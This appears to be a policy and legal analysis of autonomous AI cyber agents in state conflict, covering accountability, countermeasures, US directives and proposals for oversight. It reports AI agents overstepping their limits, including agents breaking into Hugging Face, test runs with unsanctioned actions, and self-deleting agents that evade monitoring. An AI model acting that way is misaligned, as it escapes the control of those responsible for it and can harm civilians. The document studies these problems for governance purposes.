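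OpenAI's agents were not working for a government when they broke into Hugging Face, so the breach was not an act of the United States. American courts will decide who has to pay for it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming that its safeguards were inadequate, which OpenAI disputes. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

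Blycha and colleagues want a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. A register would help identify who is responsible for agents run by companies and honest contractors, but it would do little about sabotage, because a state that wanted to remain unidentified would not register its agent.

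### When a person has to answer

To convict a commander of a war crime, prosecutors must prove what the commander knew or intended. The International Criminal Court can punish someone for a disproportionate attack only if they launched it "in the knowledge" that it would cause clearly excessive harm. Its appeal judges have read the court's general rule on intent as requiring virtual certainty about the consequences. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which is easier to prove.

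An order to wipe a hospital's records leaves evidence of who chose the target. If a commander instead leaves the choice of target to an AI agent, prosecutors would have to show that the commander knew the agent would attack the hospital while acting within its limits. If the agent broke its limits, there may be no person who both chose the attack and knew about it beforehand.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, about 8 percent of runs included an unsanctioned action. A commander who launched one operation with such an agent would have good reason to expect it to stay within its limits. If the commander launched 50, and the risk in each was independent, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one agent would overstep. The commander could therefore be virtually certain that something unauthorised would happen without knowing that it would happen in any particular attack, and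 prosecutors have to prove a particular attack. Most of the oversteps would probably also do too little harm to be crimes.

Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to stop crimes by their forces that they know about or, under the court's statute, should have known about. But this rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an AI agent cannot have the guilty mind that a crime requires. The rule might still apply to a handler who watched the agent attack a hospital and let it continue, and to the handler's commander.

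| What happened | Does the state answer? | Could a court convict someone of a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ordered the target and the effect | Yes, if the act was unlawful | Yes, if the person who gave the order had the required knowledge or intent |
| The handler let the agent choose within limits | Yes, if the act was unlawful | Only with proof that someone knew the limits would lead to such an attack |
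| The agent broke its limits | Probably, though the state may dispute that it broke an obligation | Unlikely, unless someone expected it or watched and did nothing |
| A contractor ran the agent | If the state instructed or effectively controlled the contractor, or gave it governmental powers | The same tests apply to the contractor's staff |

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is wrong if nobody can justly be held to account for what they do, as Dubber and Lazar recount. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof instead proposes "war torts", under which the state would have to compensate victims without anyone proving a crime. Compensation seems a better fit for unauthorised acts, because victims need it however the harm came about.

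Commanders could still face lesser consequences. Under American military law, a court-martial can punish negligent dereliction of duty without proof that the commander intended harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so nobody who deploys one can use its unpredictability as an excuse. They are writing about company directors and public officials, but the reasoning would also apply to an officer who launched an agent without testing it.

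### What the victim may do in return

A victim state may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. After a destructive cyberattack in 2022 that it blamed on Iran, Albania considered asking its NATO allies to invoke their mutual defence clause, but instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

The victim of an unlawful act may also take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. They may target only the responsible state, may not involve force and must aim to make that state meet its obligations. The victim should normally first demand that the other state stop, though it can act at once if its rights are in urgent danger. It should also choose reversible measures as far as possible.

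Suppose an agent belonging to state C shuts down the cargo computers at state D's main port for three days. D may suspend a treaty that gives C's airlines landing rights until C stops the attack and pays for the damage. It might also disable C's customs computers for a similar period. Proportionality requires the response to be commensurate with the injury D suffered, considering how serious the act was and which rights it affected, but the response doesn't have to be of the same kind. Cutting off the water supply to C's capital would fail this test and would probably also break obligations to protect basic rights, which countermeasures may not override.

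A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States says that any unlawful use of force can qualify. Most governments would not treat three days of lost cargo as an armed attack. France, however, has said that a cyberattack could qualify if it caused considerable economic damage.

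In self-defence, proportionality depends on what it takes to end the attack, so a lawful response can be larger or smaller than the attack. If C's agent has deleted itself and D expects no further attack, an air strike would be unlawful punishment because there is no attack left to stop. Any strike D carries out must also meet the law of war's separate limit on harm to civilians.

#### What the victim cannot see

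When D's cargo computers fail, it may not be able to tell whether a handler or the agent chose the port, even if it traces the agent to C. This makes little difference to C's responsibility. It may not affect whether D has suffered an armed attack either, since most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that this depended only on the operation's scale and effects, not on the attacker's intent. But they expected a victim of unintended damage to find it hard to show that it needed to use force.

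The degree of human control matters more to what D should do next. If C ordered the attack, pressure may persuade it to stop. If C has lost contact with its agent, C cannot obey a demand to stop, so D would do better to demand the agent's records, help in removing the agent, and compensation. D may not learn which situation it faces until C answers, and even then C has reasons to lie.

D also takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it is 80 percent sure that C was responsible, there is a one-in-five chance that its response will be an unlawful act against an innocent state. When D cannot identify the attacker but its essential interests face grave and imminent danger, it can sometimes invoke necessity. For example, if an agent were using a computer in a neutral country to attack D's power grid, D might be allowed to disable that computer, provided it had no other way to protect the grid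 and did not seriously harm the neutral country's essential interests.

Dubber and Lazar think smaller powers may want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates on its own if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off. Such an agent would have to decide who had attacked, whether a response was still necessary and how large it could be. If an accident or a third country caused the outage, the dead hand could start the conflict it was supposed to deter, with nobody in charge to accept an explanation.

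### The limits that states have set

#### The United States

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before development and again before use. It also keeps the 2012 requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) noted. The 2012 exemption for cyberspace systems remains too, so an agent that picked out substations to attack would not need the senior review required for a drone that picked out tanks.

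In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, or whether the policy still leaves out cyber capabilities. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need only an update. For agents, the exemption for cyber capabilities matters more than the definition of an autonomous weapon. ECHOTRIBBLE, as the Army has described it, would probably meet that definition.

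The memorandum requires national security agencies to use AI that is reliable, steerable, controllable and lawful. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An agent that reports as little as possible and then deletes itself would have trouble meeting that definition. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so there may be stricter or looser rules for cyber operations that are not public.

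Trump's memorandum also says that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable". In context, the phrase refers to obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It does not specify who is personally responsible if an agent harms civilians abroad.

Commentators read the memorandum in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes it as a turn toward caution. They differ partly because Small Wars Journal compares it with the Biden administration's memorandum, which it replaced, while Klare compares it with the relative freedom that Trump had first given AI companies.

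The administration has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its models in fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use them for anything it considered lawful. He sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to AP. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, but it also means that a company would need government approval to switch off a model it noticed misbehaving inside a foreign network.

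#### International rules and talks

In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support unlawful cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services to the public. If an agent damaged a power grid against the state's orders, the state could say that it had not intended the damage. Other norms fit such a case better, including one under which states should respond to requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. The norms have no enforcement mechanism, and the attacks on Viasat and on Poland's energy sector came after states had agreed to them.

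Separate UN talks have covered lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. The current group of experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. Just Security noted earlier that year that no binding agreement had emerged. Even if states agreed on a treaty, it might not cover an agent that wipes a logistics database, because the talks concern weapons that attack people and physical objects. Dubber and Lazar complain that debate about military AI has concentrated on "killer robots" and neglected software.

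The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gap, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

In September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It also announced a wider dialogue on AI, which the two governments describe differently. Such a channel could have helped in the railway example if A had used it to warn B that A's agent had gone beyond its orders. But officials can pass on only what they know, and OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The channel would be more useful if each government kept a current list of its agents and had somebody on duty who could stop them. Rivals also have to be willing to use it when relations are bad, and Moscow and Washington let their hotline lapse at such a time.

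### What the proposals would prevent

Just Security considers a blanket ban on highly autonomous agents unlikely to succeed because states want such agents too much. Dubber and Lazar add that states would find a ban hard to verify. Inspectors cannot count programs as they count missiles, and a state that reveals how it breaks into a network will lose that access when the owner fixes the flaw. A ban also would not stop criminals or the most reckless states, and it might lead defenders to relax. These arguments are strong against a ban on building agents but weaker against narrower limits on how states use them.

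#### Approval at the top

Just Security proposes that an executive-level official authorise high-risk operations on the basis of a written risk assessment, as American law already requires for other sensitive operations. Csernatoni and Pawlak likewise call for political approval. Nayak and colleagues would go further and require a legislative vote before a state deploys an agent that may attack civilian targets.

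A risk assessment could prevent the mistake in the railway example if somebody asked what else the substations supplied, but it would do little about an agent that breaks its limits after launch. Leaders also could not review every operation. If a state ran 400 operations a year and its president spent an hour on each, approvals would take ten working weeks. Lower-ranking officials would have to decide which operations were high-risk, so they would make many of the important decisions.

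A legislature's intelligence committee could check compliance by comparing the written assessments with what the agents did, if the agents kept records. A rival state could not check compliance at all, so senior approval mainly protects a government against its own mistakes. A government could adopt it without waiting for other states.

#### Forbidden targets

Just Security also calls on states to promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and to affirm that existing norms protecting critical infrastructure and civilians apply to agents. The HACCA researchers suggest starting with talks between the United States and China. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, recommends more generally that governments establish clear lines of responsibility for such agents.

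An agreement between Washington and Beijing that forbade autonomous attacks on power, water, hospitals and nuclear sites would be hard to verify, because a state accused of breaking it could say that a person had directed the attack. A ban on attacking those targets by any cyber operation would be easier to verify, because the victim would only have to show the damage and who caused it.

States would be less willing to accept the wider ban. The law of war sometimes allows an attack on a power station that serves an army, and Trump has publicly credited American expertise with turning off the lights in Caracas. The United States might sign a promise that covered only autonomous agents, because it could continue such operations with people in charge. Hospitals seem a better place to start, since the law already gives them special protection and few commanders would gain much by attacking them.

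Both countries also have a strong interest in protecting nuclear command systems. An agent can avoid these systems only if it recognises them, and neither government wants to give the other a list of the satellites and ground stations on which its nuclear forces depend. They could agree that an agent must withdraw if it finds signs of a nuclear connection. That might prevent some accidents, but an agent that withdrew would leave no proof of why it had been there.

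#### Monitoring agents at work

The European proposals concentrate on what agents do after deployment, because a certificate issued beforehand is a poor guide to a system whose behaviour changes with its tools and surroundings. Csernatoni and Pawlak want continuous monitoring, clear limits on what agents may do, logs of their actions, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and a way to suspend agents whose behaviour changes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would lead the exchange of reports between national response teams and industry.

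These measures might have shortened the Hugging Face incident, because some OpenAI staff had noticed odd behaviour weeks before anyone understood it. Regulators could inspect a company's logs and fine it for keeping none. They have no such power over a foreign army, and the AI Act would still not cover Europe's own armed forces.

Csernatoni and Pawlak also favor monitoring the services that attackers need, such as AI models, rented computers and payment systems. In mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, which in effect disabled them for every customer. A government can therefore cut off a commercial model, but this order also cut off defenders who were using the two models. Controls on services would hinder criminals and less capable states most, because a major power can run its own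 model on its own computers.

#### Working without computers

Dubber and Lazar want essential services to keep working when their computers fail. They recommend dividing networks so that an intruder in the water system cannot reach the power system, letting staff run equipment by hand, and keeping critical records in a form that needs no computer. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand.

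Unlike the other proposals, backups help no matter who attacks or whether the agent obeyed its orders. In the earlier example of a depot and a hospital on one server, wiping the depot's data would cause an expected 0.2 deaths, all from the chance of a week without patient records. If printed summaries of each patient's medicines and allergies prevented three quarters of those deaths, the expected number would fall to 0.05. Nobody would need to verify a treaty, and the summaries would be just as useful after a fire or a failed software update.

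Staff cannot run a modern bank or a national payment system by hand, and printed records don't help if an intruder altered the data before anyone printed it. Manual systems also need trained people and regular practice. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that operators have long neglected advice to maintain them, often because of the cost. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect utilities, hospitals and local authorities to be among the most vulnerable to agents, and want governments to give them targeted support as well as rules.
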